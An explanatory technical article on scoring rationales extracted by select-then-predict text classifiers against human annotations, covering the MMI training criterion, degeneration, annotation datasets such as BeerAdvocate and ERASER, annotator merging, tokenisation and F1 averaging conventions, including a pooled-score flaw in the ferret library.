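# Scoring extracted rationales by token overlap with human causal annotations

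## Extracted rationales and what overlap with human marks could show

In natural language processing, a rationale is a subset of the words in a text that a person or a program gives as the reason for the text's label. People produce rationales by highlighting words, and some text classifiers produce them by selecting a few words of the input and predicting the label from those words alone. Researchers commonly score a classifier's rationale by counting the tokens (words and punctuation marks) it shares with a human one. Precision is the share of selected tokens that the person also marked, recall is the share of marked tokens that the model also selected, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Published papers disagree about what a high or low score is evidence for.

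*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes a beer review with a positive aroma label. The reviewer admits to being "useless on the sniff test in these smoky bars" and could make out only "a malty cherry whiff". In the next sentence, the reviewer moves on to the palate and writes that the beer "felt very smooth and went down very easily". Human annotators marked the remark about smell. A standard classifier, trained to predict the aroma label and allowed to select about a tenth of the text, selected only words about the palate but still correctly predicted "positive".

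The overlap is zero, so the model and the person selected different words. One could also argue that the model's words are not what made the aroma label positive, since smoothness in the mouth is not a smell. But the selection probably does not misrepresent how the model reached its prediction, because the part of the model that made the prediction received only the palate words.

### How a select-then-predict model works

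Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the design, which later papers abbreviate to RNP. It consists of two neural networks in a row, an extractor and a predictor. (Lei and colleagues called them the generator and the encoder, and other papers write "explainer" for the extractor.)

The extractor reads the whole text, $X = (x_1, \ldots, x_l)$, and computes each token's probability of selection. Sampling from these probabilities gives a binary mask $M = (m_1, \ldots, m_l)$. Multiplying the text by the mask, token by token, gives the rationale $Z = M \odot X$, which keeps the selected tokens and replaces the others with zeros. The predictor makes a prediction from $Z$, and training adjusts both networks to reduce a loss that compares this prediction with the label.

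The extractor is trained without labels for which tokens are correct. In the beer experiments of Lei and colleagues, the only supervision came from the reviewers' star ratings, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the loss was the squared distance between the predicted and actual ratings. Later work mostly turns the ratings into two classes and uses cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the predictor gives less probability to the correct class. Because the extractor makes a hard choice between 0 and 1 for each token, the gradient can't be calculated in the usual way. Lei and colleagues sampled a few masks for each text and estimated the gradient from the value of the training objective for each mask. Many later implementations use a smooth approximation to the sampling step.

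The training goal behind the design is the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion:

$$\max_{M} \; I(Y; Z) \;=\; \max_{M} \; \big[ H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z) \big], \qquad Z = M \odot X.$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone reads the text, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains after reading the rationale. The dataset fixes $H(Y)$, so maximising the mutual information means choosing the tokens that leave the least uncertainty about the label. The predictor's cross-entropy stands in for $H(Y \mid Z)$, which nobody can compute directly. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, note that if both networks are powerful enough, the best solution to the joint training problem also selects the best masks under MMI.

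In training, $Y$ is the label in the dataset. Yet when Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) define the criterion in *Invariant Rationalization*, they call $Y$ the model output, and a few lines later they distinguish the true outcome from the model's predictions. Using $Y$ for both makes it easy to confuse a rationale that is informative about the label with one that explains an output.

MMI on its own would permit the extractor to select the entire text, since extra words never reduce the information available. Lei and colleagues therefore added a penalty for length and fragmentation:

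$$\Omega(M) = \lambda_1 \sum_{t=1}^{l} m_t + \lambda_2 \sum_{t=2}^{l} |m_t - m_{t-1}|.$$

The $\lambda_1$ term counts the selected tokens. The $\lambda_2$ term counts how often the mask switches between 0 and 1, so it favours phrases over scattered words. For example, the ten-token masks 0011100000 and 0100100100 both select three tokens, but the first switches twice and the second six times.

More recent papers, among them both of those by Liu and his co-authors cited in this section, replace the count with a target:

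$$\Omega(M) = \lambda_1 \left| \frac{1}{l}\sum_{t=1}^{l} m_t - s \right| + \lambda_2 \sum_{t=2}^{l} |m_t - m_{t-1}|.$$

Here $s$ is the desired sparsity, the share of the text that the extractor should select. With $s = 0.3$, both ten-token masks have a length penalty of zero. Chang and colleagues also use a stricter variant, in which the extractor must select a single block of fixed length. In either case the experimenter largely decides in advance how much text the model will select, which affects recall.

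### Where the selection goes wrong

MMI rewards any token that helps to predict the label, even if the token belongs to a spurious feature, which is a part of the input that correlates with the label without determining it. The palate sentence in the Portland review is a spurious feature because beers that taste good tend to smell good too. Lei and colleagues found an average correlation of 63.5% between the ratings of different aspects. Chang and colleagues give a small numerical example in which the smell sentence, the palate sentence and the overall verdict each match the smell label 90% of the time. In that case, MMI does not favor the smell sentence over the other two.

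Degeneration is a different failure, in which the extractor uses its selection to pass the label to the predictor. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes an extractor that selects only the first word of every negative text and only the last word of every positive one. The rationale is as short as possible, and the predictor can recover the label perfectly from the position of the selected word, but the rationale is worthless as an explanation. This can happen because the extractor reads the full text and can work out the label itself. Real models drift towards this behaviour. For a review complaining of a cloudy beer with "no head, no lacing", one model in the same paper selected a full stop, the word "looks", and the word "no" twice.

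A bad selection may also be an accident of training. The predictor learns only from what the extractor selects, so it becomes good at reading those tokens and stays bad at reading the rest. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* gives an example with a text of two sentences, the first more informative than the second. If the extractor selects the first sentence and the predictor has specialised in it, the payoff is −1, the highest possible. If both have settled on the second sentence, the payoff is −2. Switching only the extractor then lowers the payoff to −10, and switching only the predictor lowers it to −20, so the pair stays with the worse sentence. A low overlap score may therefore reflect a training run that got stuck, even where the MMI criterion favours the right tokens.

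### Three claims behind one score

Someone who reports that a model's rationales overlap well with human marks may be making any of three claims.

An extracted rationale is plausible if the selected tokens match what people consider the reason for the task label. It is causal if those tokens determine the label, rather than merely occurring alongside whatever does. It is faithful to a particular model if that model relied on those tokens for its output.

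Even in ordinary cases, an explanation can have some of these properties without the others. The palate words in the Portland review are neither plausible nor causal for the aroma label, but they are what the predictor used. Chang and colleagues note that MMI in general may select text that does not explain the true relation between input and outcome but still faithfully reflects the model's behaviour. If a separate tool, applied to an ordinary classifier after training, highlighted "malty cherry whiff" when the classifier had relied on "very smooth", the explanation would be plausible and right about the label but wrong about the model.

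Plausibility does not guarantee causality either. The human marks in the beer data cover whole sentences, so a model that selected "in these smoky bars" would match the annotator's marks on words that have nothing to do with the beer's smell. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007), the first study to collect rationales, reports a stranger case. Two people read the same movie reviews and marked their reasons for calling each one positive or negative. Four passages that one of them marked as reasons for a positive verdict partly overlapped with passages the other marked as reasons for a negative one. A token count would record agreement there, even though the two readers took the words to support opposite verdicts.

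Researchers who build select-then-predict models often treat faithfulness as guaranteed by the architecture. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls this property "certification of exclusion", meaning that no unselected part of the input contributes to the prediction. Zeros replace every unselected token before the input reaches the predictor, so swapping one unselected word for another does not change the output if the mask stays the same. Attention weights, an older way of showing which words matter, do not guarantee this, because a word with a low weight can still have a large effect on the prediction.

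That argument depends on the mask staying the same, but the extractor reads the whole text, and changing an unselected word may change which words it selects. In a degenerate model, the predictor depends only on the surviving first or last word. The guarantee still holds, but the actual grounds for the output lie in text that the rationale omits. The guarantee also does not establish that the predictor used every token inside the mask, only that tokens outside it had no direct influence. Tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness address that question by comparing predictions with and without the rationale.

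With faithfulness apparently settled, overlap can serve another purpose. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that exclusion allows them to "focus solely on plausibility", but they also call overlap with human marks a robust metric for "rationale causality". They connect the two by assuming that annotators assign the label by observing the features that cause it, and they support this assumption with a causal graph of how the data arose. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, repeat the statement about causality and state their aim more explicitly. They describe the framework as "data-centric", meaning that it is intended to explain the connection between a text and its task label, which exists independently of any model, rather than the output of a specific model.

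This position is coherent, and under it the score is at least meant to measure something that human marks might reveal. But it is little help to someone who wants to know why a particular classifier rejected a particular document.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) draw a weaker conclusion from the same scores in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that provide rationales. They write that agreement with human rationales assesses plausibility but does not establish whether the model relied on those rationales for its prediction. They accept the architectural argument that models which pass only hard-selected snippets to the classifier give faithful explanations by construction. But their benchmark also has to accommodate models that assign soft scores to tokens, which does not guarantee that low-scoring tokens are excluded from the prediction, so they measure faithfulness separately. They also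 do not infer from overlap that the selected tokens cause the label. Their reading is the safer default because it needs no premise beyond the marks themselves. Anyone who interprets the score causally also has to defend the assumption that what people marked is what determined the label.

### How human marks became the answer key

Human rationales were first collected to train classifiers, not to grade explanations. Zaidan and colleagues wanted to train better classifiers from fewer examples, and they reasoned that someone who had already read a document to label it could explain the label with little extra effort. Marking reasons roughly doubled the time per document for most of their annotators. One author marked passages in 1,800 movie reviews, averaging between eight and nine per review.

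The researchers used the marks to train a support vector machine (SVM). For each review they made "contrast" copies, each with a marked passage removed, and required the SVM to be less confident about the copy than about the original. Accuracy at the largest training size rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. When they instead deleted the marked passages from the training documents, an ordinary SVM did significantly worse on the test reviews, an early hint that the marks had captured much of the usable signal about the label. The unmarked text also helped learning. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, then built a statistical model of how an annotator chooses what to highlight, again so that a learner could benefit from the marks.

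Lei and colleagues reversed this arrangement in 2016 by training their model without human rationales and using human marks only to test it. The marks came from a collection of beer reviews in which Julian McAuley and colleagues had labelled each sentence of about 1,000 reviews with the aspect or aspects it covers. Those annotators were sorting sentences by topic, not giving reasons for a rating, so using their labels as an answer key assumes that a sentence about smell is the reason for a smell score.

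Lei and colleagues reported precision and the share of text selected, but not recall. Their better extractor selected between 7% and 14% of the words, with a precision of 96.3% for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. An SVM that selected its highest-weighted words and word pairs had a precision between 21.6% and 38.3%. But they had first filtered the training reviews to weaken the correlation between aspects, which made sentences about other aspects much less useful for predicting a rating.

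*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) kept the same definition of precision. Chang and colleagues also reported recall and F1, and deliberately trained on reviews whose aspects were highly correlated. With twenty selected words and appearance as the target, the RNP design reached a precision of only 13.5%, against 58.0% for their own method, although the two differed by less than four points in predictive accuracy. The task and training set differed from those Lei and colleagues had used, so the fall from 96.3% has more than one possible cause. Still, Chang and colleagues' comparison of the two methods gave researchers a reason to use overlap to detect spurious features, since the methods differed much more in precision than in accuracy.

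In *ERASER*, DeYoung and colleagues extended the practice beyond beer reviews. They gathered seven datasets with human rationales, covering tasks from sentiment to medical evidence and fact-checking, and scored models' rationales with token-level precision, recall and F1, among other measures. One dataset was the movie review collection that Zaidan and Eisner had built for training. Its original guidelines told annotators that they didn't need to go out of their way to mark everything and could skim a plot summary even if they missed a rationale there. This was sensible for training, but it left the marks too incomplete for reliable scoring, because a model loses precision when it selects a good reason the annotator skipped. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected new, comprehensive marks for the last two of the collection's ten parts.

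## Choosing and preparing the human annotations

Precision, recall and F1 compare a model's selection with an annotated rationale, so their meaning depends on what the annotators marked. Evaluations of extracted rationales commonly use BeerAdvocate, HotelReview, the ERASER collection or HateXplain. Annotators for these collections followed different instructions, and anyone using their marks still has to decide how to merge them and match them to a model's tokens.

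### What the beer annotators marked

BeerAdvocate is a website where people review and rate beers. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, collected nearly 1.6 million of its reviews. The reviewers themselves gave the ratings, one each for look, smell, taste and feel, and one for the beer overall. (Later papers write "appearance" for look, "aroma" for smell and "palate" for feel.)

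McAuley and colleagues needed labelled sentences to test a program they were building to identify which aspect each sentence of a review discusses. Annotators gave each sentence a single aspect or the label "ambiguous/irrelevant". Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, labelled 1,000 reviews containing 9,245 sentences, but they matched the researchers' own labels only about 30% of the time. The researchers then hired two people who could answer some simple questions about beer. Both labelled the same 1,000 reviews independently, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.93, compared with 0.11 for the crowd workers.

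Kappa measures agreement beyond what guessing would produce. McAuley and colleagues define it as

$$\kappa = \frac{p - 1/K}{1 - 1/K},$$

where $p$ is the share of sentences on which two annotators agree and $K$ is the number of aspects. With five aspects, random guessing gives $p = 0.2$ and a kappa of 0. A kappa of 0.93 means that the two experts chose the same aspect for about 94% of the sentences.

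Such a topic label differs from a reason. For example, one review in the collection begins "Dark brown with a light tan head, minimal lace and low retention". The whole sentence is labeled as look, whether or not the low retention (the foam soon collapses) counted against the beer.

Later papers describe these marks in conflicting ways. *What made you do this?* (2018) correctly says that people selected full sentences describing the relevant aspect. *SIMPLE* (2022) says they marked the words that "best describe the review score", which would be a different task.

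To collect reasons for labels, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, gave five students 100 positive and 100 negative reviews for each of three beer aspects, with the label showing. The students highlighted short, coherent passages that were sufficient to support the label, and they could reverse a label they thought was wrong. The researchers used these highlights to train classifiers. The highlights are separate from the roughly 1,000 reviews that most beer evaluations use as a test set.

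The two sets of marks are similar in length. The students marked an average of 21.4 tokens for look, 17.6 for aroma and 13.0 for palate. For the set that McAuley and colleagues annotated, *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* reports averages of 22.6, 18.4 and 13.4 for the same aspects. This suggests that people who look for the reason behind a beer rating mostly mark whole sentences about the aspect. If so, topic labels are a tolerable substitute for reasons. The evidence is weak, because the reviews are different and passages of equal length can contain different kinds of words. Neither set comes from the people who gave the ratings, which matters for any causal interpretation of the score.

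### Hotel reviews, sizes and label balance

The students also annotated hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, 200 each for location, service and cleanliness, under the same instructions. The HotelReview test sets in later papers appear to use these annotations, since the sizes and the share of marked text closely match. Liu and colleagues report the following figures for the annotated reviews.

| Test set | Positive | Negative | Tokens marked |
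|---|---|---|---|
| Beer-Appearance | 923 | 13 | 18.5% |
| Beer-Aroma | 848 | 29 | 15.6% |
| Beer-Palate | 785 | 20 | 12.4% |
| Hotel-Location | 104 | 96 | 8.5% |
| Hotel-Service | 101 | 99 | 11.5% |
| Hotel-Cleanliness | 99 | 101 | 8.9% |

The small departures from 100 and 100 in the hotel sets would result if the students reversed a few labels. The beer totals are smaller than the 994 annotated reviews that Lei and colleagues counted, probably because turning ratings into two classes usually means dropping reviews with middling ratings. Two papers that report results on "the beer annotations" may therefore have scored different reviews.

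An evaluator can learn almost nothing from 13 negative reviews about how a model explains a negative verdict on a beer's appearance. If a model selects the right sentence in 10 of the 13, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on negative reviews runs from about 46% to 95%, a range that includes both poor and excellent performance.

The overall score also barely reflects failures on negative reviews, because they make up only 1.4% of the set. An extractor could select a single comma from every negative review and lose at most 1.4 points from an F1 averaged over reviews. That extractor would be degenerate, since the predictor could use the comma as a signal for "negative". Classification accuracy barely reflects failures on negative reviews either, because a model that always answers "positive" is right 98.6% of the time.

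Liu and colleagues balance the training data by sampling from the positive reviews, so half of the training reviews are negative, though few of the test reviews are. Scoring positive and negative reviews separately at least makes this gap visible. The hotel sets are balanced enough for a rough comparison between classes. For beer, Bao and colleagues collected annotations that include about 100 negative reviews per aspect. An evaluator could score against those after checking that none of the reviews were in the training data.

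### Original and decorrelated beer reviews

Researchers train on two versions of the beer data. In the original, the ratings of different aspects are naturally correlated. Lei and colleagues made a decorrelated version by fitting a linear regression to predict each aspect's rating from the other four, then selecting the reviews with the largest prediction errors, such as those of a beer that looked good but smelled bad. They stopped when the correlation among the selected reviews began to rise sharply, which left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They did not use taste as a target because its correlation with the overall rating stayed above 50% even after filtering.

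The original version can show whether a method finds the sentences about the target aspect when sentences about other aspects also predict the label. Liu and colleagues use it because they study spurious correlation. The decorrelated version is better suited to testing whether the extractor and predictor can learn to work together at all. A high score on it is weak evidence that a method resists spurious features, because the filtering has removed much of the correlation between those features and the label.

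Running the same method on both versions is more informative than running it on either alone, and *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (2022) includes experiments of this kind. If overlap is high after decorrelated training but low after original training, the correlated aspects are the likely cause of the low overlap. If it is low after both, the cause is more likely to be degeneration or a training run that got stuck. The two runs should use the same amount of training data. The original appearance set has only 12,897 negative training reviews, so balancing it leaves about 26,000 reviews, far fewer than the decorrelated set contains.

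### ERASER and HateXplain

Most of the annotations in ERASER's seven datasets come from the people who first built the datasets. The typical annotation varies from one dataset to another, from a word or two to a long paragraph. The table gives figures from DeYoung and colleagues, with lengths and shares for the training data.

| Dataset | What the label decides | Average length of a mark, in tokens | Text marked | Human agreement (F1) |
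|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a medical trial found an effect on an outcome | 39.3 | 1.3% | not measured |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes/no question about a Wikipedia article | 110.2 | 6.6% | 0.617 |
| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is positive | 7.7 | 9.4% | 0.799 |
| FEVER | Whether a source supports or refutes a claim | 31.3 | 20.0% | 0.871 |
| MultiRC | Whether an answer to a reading question is correct | 21.5 | 17.4% | 0.749 |
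| CoS-E | Which of five answers to a common-sense question is right | 7.4 | 26.6% | 0.654 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, or neither | 1.8 | 27.3% | 0.799 |

Annotations in ERASER usually mark whole sentences, but the movie annotators marked shorter spans and the e-SNLI annotators marked words. The e-SNLI instructions also partly determined where annotators placed their marks. If the first sentence entailed the second, annotators had to highlight at least one word in the first. For a contradiction they had to highlight words in both, and for a neutral pair they could highlight words only in the second. A model could learn these rules and increase its overlap with the annotations without identifying anything about what the sentences mean.

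DeYoung and colleagues also paid for new annotations on some of the test documents. They hired two fluent English speakers for the movie reviews and four medical professionals for Evidence Inference, and used three Mechanical Turk workers per document for BoolQ. Annotating a medical article took 31 minutes on average, and annotating a movie review took five.

HateXplain consists of about 20,000 social media posts. Annotators classed each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words behind their judgement. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) describes the highlights as phrases covering about 19% of the tokens. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) lists three annotators for the test posts and leaves out the normal posts when scoring rationales. An evaluator who keeps them needs a rule for scoring posts with no highlighted words.

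### What agreement between people implies for a model's score

The agreement figures for ERASER come from different procedures. For BoolQ, DeYoung and colleagues compared each of the three annotators with the majority vote and obtained a mean F1 of 0.617. That figure is somewhat generous because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority. For FEVER, members of the research team marked 24 documents themselves and compared the result with the existing marks, which gave 0.871. The gap may partly reflect the different procedures as well as the difficulty of the tasks.

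Agreement between annotators limits the score to expect from a model, because a model can't predict which of several reasonable readings a particular annotator will choose. Suppose one person marks tokens 1 to 6 of a sentence and another marks tokens 4 to 9. They share three tokens, so the F1 between them is 0.5. A model that reproduced the second person's marks perfectly would also score 0.5 against the first person's.

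A model can, however, score higher than human agreement. One that selected all nine tokens would score 0.8 against either person, well above the two people's score against each other. A model with an F1 above the human figure may only have learned to select everything that someone might mark. The human figure is more useful for judging whether a low score is surprising. An F1 of 0.60 is about what an individual annotator achieves on BoolQ, but on FEVER it would be far below the score of the people who checked the marks.

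Mihaila lists an agreement coefficient of 0.46 for HateXplain, but Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, describe the dataset as having strong reliability between annotators. The 0.46 may well refer to agreement on the class of the post rather than on the marked words. If so, it is a reason to doubt some of the labels, but it doesn't directly measure how much two people's highlights overlap. It also isn't comparable with the 0.617 for BoolQ, which is an F1. A comparable human reference point for HateXplain would be the token F1 between its annotators, computed from their individual marks.

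### Merging several annotators

When several people mark the same text, an evaluator usually combines their marks into one reference. The union keeps every token that anyone marked, the intersection keeps only tokens that everyone marked, and a majority vote keeps tokens that more than half of the annotators marked. The choice can change a score considerably. Suppose three annotators mark tokens 3–4, 3–6 and 4–8 of a post, and a model selects tokens 4–6. The model's token-level F1 is 0.67 against the union, 0.86 against the majority vote and 0.50 against the intersection.

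| Rule | Reference tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 3–8 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Majority | 3–6 | 100% | 75% | 0.86 |
| Intersection | 4 | 33% | 100% | 0.50 |

Using the union of the human annotations as the reference, instead of their intersection, cannot lower precision, because the reference only gains tokens. Recall usually falls, because the extracted rationale has more tokens to cover.

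"Majority" is ambiguous when only two annotators gave rationales. Eilertsen and colleagues keep a HateXplain token if at least 50% of the annotators who gave a rationale marked it. With three annotators this requires two votes, but with two annotators one vote is enough, so the rule becomes a union. In ERASER's movie reviews, comparing two annotators with their majority gave a recall of 0.989 and a precision of 0.693. Requiring both votes would explain the near-perfect recall, because each annotator would then have marked every token in the reference. "Majority" therefore seems to have meant union in one project and intersection in the other, so a paper should state how ties were resolved.

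Kamp and colleagues compared the union and the intersection on HateXplain, using four small transformer classifiers. They measured how far the predicted probability changed when the classifier saw only the marked words, how well a model could learn to identify those words, and whether directing a classifier's attention towards them during training improved its predictions. The union did better on the first measure for all four classifiers and mostly on the other two. Kamp and colleagues conclude that words on which annotators disagree can still be useful to a model.

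This only weakly supports using the union as an answer key. The union keeps more of the text, which probably helps preserve a prediction regardless of which extra words it includes. Kamp and colleagues also did not test a majority vote or score any model's selection by its overlap with the two versions.

A majority vote is a reasonable default with three or more annotators, if the evaluator chooses it before seeing the results. It also helps to report precision against the union of the annotations, which shows how often the model selected words that no annotator marked, and recall against their intersection, which shows how often it missed words that every annotator marked. Averaging the annotators' marks would preserve their disagreement, but the resulting graded marks need a different score.

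### Sufficient or exhaustive marks

An annotator can mark just enough text to justify the label, or every passage that supports it. DeYoung and colleagues call the second kind of annotation comprehensive, and their new annotations show that asking for it increases the amount of text marked. In the movie reviews, the original annotations cover 7.5% of the validation text, while the comprehensive ones cover 19.1%. The number of marked passages per review rises from about 8 to about 12, and their average length rises from 6.6 tokens to 12.8. In Evidence Inference, the share of text marked rises from 1.4% to 4.5%, because annotators found about five passages per question instead of one or two.

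A movie review of average length, 774 tokens, illustrates the effect on the scores. At the rates above, a sufficient marking would cover about 58 tokens and an exhaustive one about 148. Suppose the 58 lie within the 148, and a model selects 90 tokens, all of them good reasons.

If the model's 90 tokens include the annotator's 58, its precision is 64% and its recall is 100% against the sufficient marks. Against the exhaustive marks, its precision is 100% and its recall is 61%. The F1 barely changes (0.78 and 0.76), but judged by precision and recall against the sufficient marks, the model appears to select too many tokens when it actually selects too few.

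If the model had instead chosen the other 90 good tokens, its precision and recall against the sufficient marks would both be zero, even though every token it selected was a valid reason. Sufficient marks are therefore a poor basis for penalising a selection, and recall against them measures only whether the model found the passages one annotator happened to choose.

The beer annotators labeled every sentence, so their marks cover everything they considered relevant to an aspect, along with any filler in the relevant sentences, while the students who annotated the hotel reviews aimed for short, sufficient passages. On Hotel-Cleanliness, when models select about a tenth of the text, Liu and colleagues report precision between 32.5% and 35.1% for all five methods they compare. Such similar results could mean that the students left many valid reasons unmarked, although the methods may also share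 a weakness. Having a second person mark 50 of the reviews exhaustively would help settle this, and would take a few hours at the pace of ERASER's movie annotators.

### From marked words to a model's tokens

People mark words or stretches of characters, but most current language models split text into subword tokens. A tokeniser might divide "skunky" into three pieces and leave "aroma" whole. The evaluator has to transfer the marks to these pieces. Mihaila marks every piece of a word if any piece is marked. For highlighted stretches of text, Eilertsen and colleagues use the character positions the tokeniser records for each piece to find which pieces the highlight covers.

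Either method produces a usable reference, but counting pieces gives more weight to words that the tokeniser splits. If a person marks "skunky aroma" and the model selects only "aroma", recall is one half when counting words and one quarter when counting pieces. Kamp and colleagues note that tokens also align with rationales differently in models with different tokenisers, and that there is no straightforward way to resolve this when comparing the models.

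A practical workaround is to convert each model's selection back into words and count those when scoring. The evaluator then needs a rule for partly selected words, such as counting a word as selected if the model selected any of its pieces. The evaluator should apply the same rule to all the models and treat punctuation the same way for each. *What made you do this?* removes punctuation from the beer reviews, while other papers keep it.

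Annotations are also lost when the evaluator truncates a text to fit the model's maximum input length. Liu and colleagues truncate reviews at 256 tokens, which affects few beer reviews because their average length is about 127. Eilertsen and colleagues truncate HateXplain posts at 128 tokens. Truncation affects the longer ERASER documents much more. BERT, a widely used language model, accepts 512 tokens at a time, while the average BoolQ article has about 3,600 and the average Evidence Inference article about 4,800.

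Suppose an evaluator cuts the 774-token movie review at 512 tokens. If its 148 marked tokens are spread evenly, about 98 remain. A model that selects 80 of those has a recall of 82% against the shortened reference and 54% against the full one. The first figure measures how well the model selects from the text it received, while the second measures how much of the human rationale a user of the system would see. Recall against the full reference is fairer for comparing models with different input limits.

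Merging the annotators' marks on the original words, before any tokenisation, gives every model the same reference. The evaluator can then map that reference to each model's tokens, apply the length limit, and count how many marked words the limit removed. If some documents lose all their marks, the paper should report how many and whether they were dropped or scored as misses.

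## Computing the scores and comparing them fairly

Once the human marks and a model's selection refer to the same words, scoring a document takes three counts. Let $a$ be the number of selected tokens, $b$ the number of annotated tokens and $o$ the number of tokens in both sets. Then

$$P = \frac{o}{a}, \qquad R = \frac{o}{b}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2o}{a+b}.$$

The last expression comes from putting $o/a$ and $o/b$ into the harmonic mean and simplifying. It also works when the model selected nothing, in which case precision is $0/0$ but F1 is 0 as long as the annotator marked something.

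The table applies these formulas to two documents. The model does well on A, which is short, and badly on B, which is long.

| | Selected | Annotated | Shared | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| Document B | 20 | 20 | 4 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Average of A and B | | | | 0.475 | 0.400 | 0.433 |
| Pooled counts | 24 | 25 | 7 | 0.292 | 0.280 | 0.286 |

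### Averaging over documents

Macro averaging, which scores each document and then averages the scores, gives an F1 of 0.433. Micro averaging, or pooling, adds up the counts across documents before dividing, and gives 0.286 for the same model and annotations.

Pooled F1 is an average of the documents' F1 scores, weighted by $a+b$. Document A has a weight of 9 and document B a weight of 40, so B accounts for 82% of the pooled score. Per-document averaging is better for measuring how well the model explains a typical document, since someone reading an explanation sees one document at a time. Pooling is less erratic when annotations are very short. If an annotator marked a single word, one hit or miss can move that document's F1 between 0 and 1. But pooling also gives a document more weight when the model selects more of its tokens.

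Some evaluators may instead average precision and recall over the documents and take the harmonic mean of the two averages. For A and B this gives 0.434, almost the same as averaging the F1 scores, but the two methods can differ widely. Suppose a person marked 10 tokens in one document and the model selects 2 tokens, both among the 10. In another document, the person marked 2 tokens and the model selects 10, including both of those. Precision and recall are 1 and 0.2 in the first document and 0.2 and 1 in the second. Both average 0.6, so their harmonic mean is also 0.6, but the F1 of each document is only 0.333.

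An average of F1 scores cannot exceed the harmonic mean of the average precision and average recall, because the harmonic mean is a concave function. A reader can use this to guess how the scores in a published table were averaged.

### How the ferret library computes the scores

ferret, an open-source Python library for evaluating explanations of text classifiers, computes both averages. Comments in the code credit ERASER's scoring script for the method.

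The library first turns the token scores into a selection. It can drop the special tokens that a tokeniser adds at the start and end of a text. One function then selects the $k$ highest-scoring tokens and represents the selection as a list of zeros and ones. Another checks that this list is as long as the list of human marks and counts the selected, annotated and shared tokens. From these counts the library computes precision, recall and F1, setting F1 to 0 if precision or recall is 0.

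To score a whole dataset, the library sums each of the three counts and three scores across the documents. Dividing the summed F1 scores by the number of documents gives the per-document average, and applying the formulas to the summed counts gives the pooled score. The function that combines the documents returns the per-document F1 by default and the pooled F1 if the evaluator specifies "micro".

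The code has no guard against dividing by zero when it computes precision and recall. If a document has no human marks, recall is undefined and precision is 0, so F1 is 0 and the document counts as a complete failure. If the extracted rationale is also empty, precision, recall and F1 are all undefined. One such document makes the average F1 for the whole dataset undefined, which an evaluator would at least notice.

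A less visible problem arises when the helper function returns no list at all. The library then stores six zeros for the document, including one for the number of annotated tokens. Suppose this happens for a document C with 10 annotated tokens. The per-document F1 for A, B and C correctly falls to 0.289, but the pooled F1 stays at 0.286 because the total omits C's annotated tokens. With those 10 tokens included, pooled recall is $7/35$ and pooled F1 is $14/59$, or 0.237. Finding the documents with six zeros and restoring their annotated counts corrects this error in ferret's pooled scores.

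The evaluator must also decide how to score documents without marks. Suppose 400 of 1,000 social media posts have no highlighted words, and a model that always selects something has an average F1 of 0.60 on the rest. Including the 400 posts, where it scores 0, lowers its average to 0.36. If another model has the same F1 on the marked posts but selects nothing in the other 400, and the evaluator counts this as perfect agreement, its average is 0.76. It is clearer to score only the posts with marks and report separately how often each model selected words in the others.

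### Averaging conventions mixed in one table

Published tables usually multiply the scores by 100 and sometimes combine rows that different research groups computed in different ways. In 2024, Liu and colleagues compared their method, MRD, with results copied from *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023). MRD selects the tokens whose removal most changes the prediction. *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* had proposed causal rationalization (CR), which rewards selecting tokens that are both necessary and sufficient for the label. All of these models use BERT and select about 10% of the text.

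| Method and dataset | Precision | Recall | Printed F1 | Harmonic mean of printed precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR, Beer-Appearance | 59.7 | 31.6 | 39.0 | 41.3 |
| MRD, Beer-Appearance | 75.0 | 43.0 | 54.6 | 54.7 |
| CR, Beer-Aroma | 68.0 | 42.0 | 49.1 | 51.9 |
| MRD, Beer-Aroma | 71.7 | 44.8 | 55.1 | 55.1 |

The F1 scores in the MRD rows are within a tenth of a point of the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but those in the copied CR rows are not. Liu and colleagues copied ten F1 scores for CR and four other methods, and nine of them are between 0.8 and 4.2 points below the harmonic mean.

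The likely explanation is that Zhang and colleagues computed F1 for each document and averaged the results. Their hotel results support this. On Hotel-Location, CR has a precision of 39.4, a recall of 44.2 and an F1 of 36.9. A harmonic mean always lies between the two numbers it combines, so this F1 cannot have been computed from the printed precision and recall. Averaging per-document F1 scores can give an F1 below both, as in the earlier example where precision and recall averaged 0.6 and F1 averaged 0.333. The other four methods in the hotel comparison show the same pattern.

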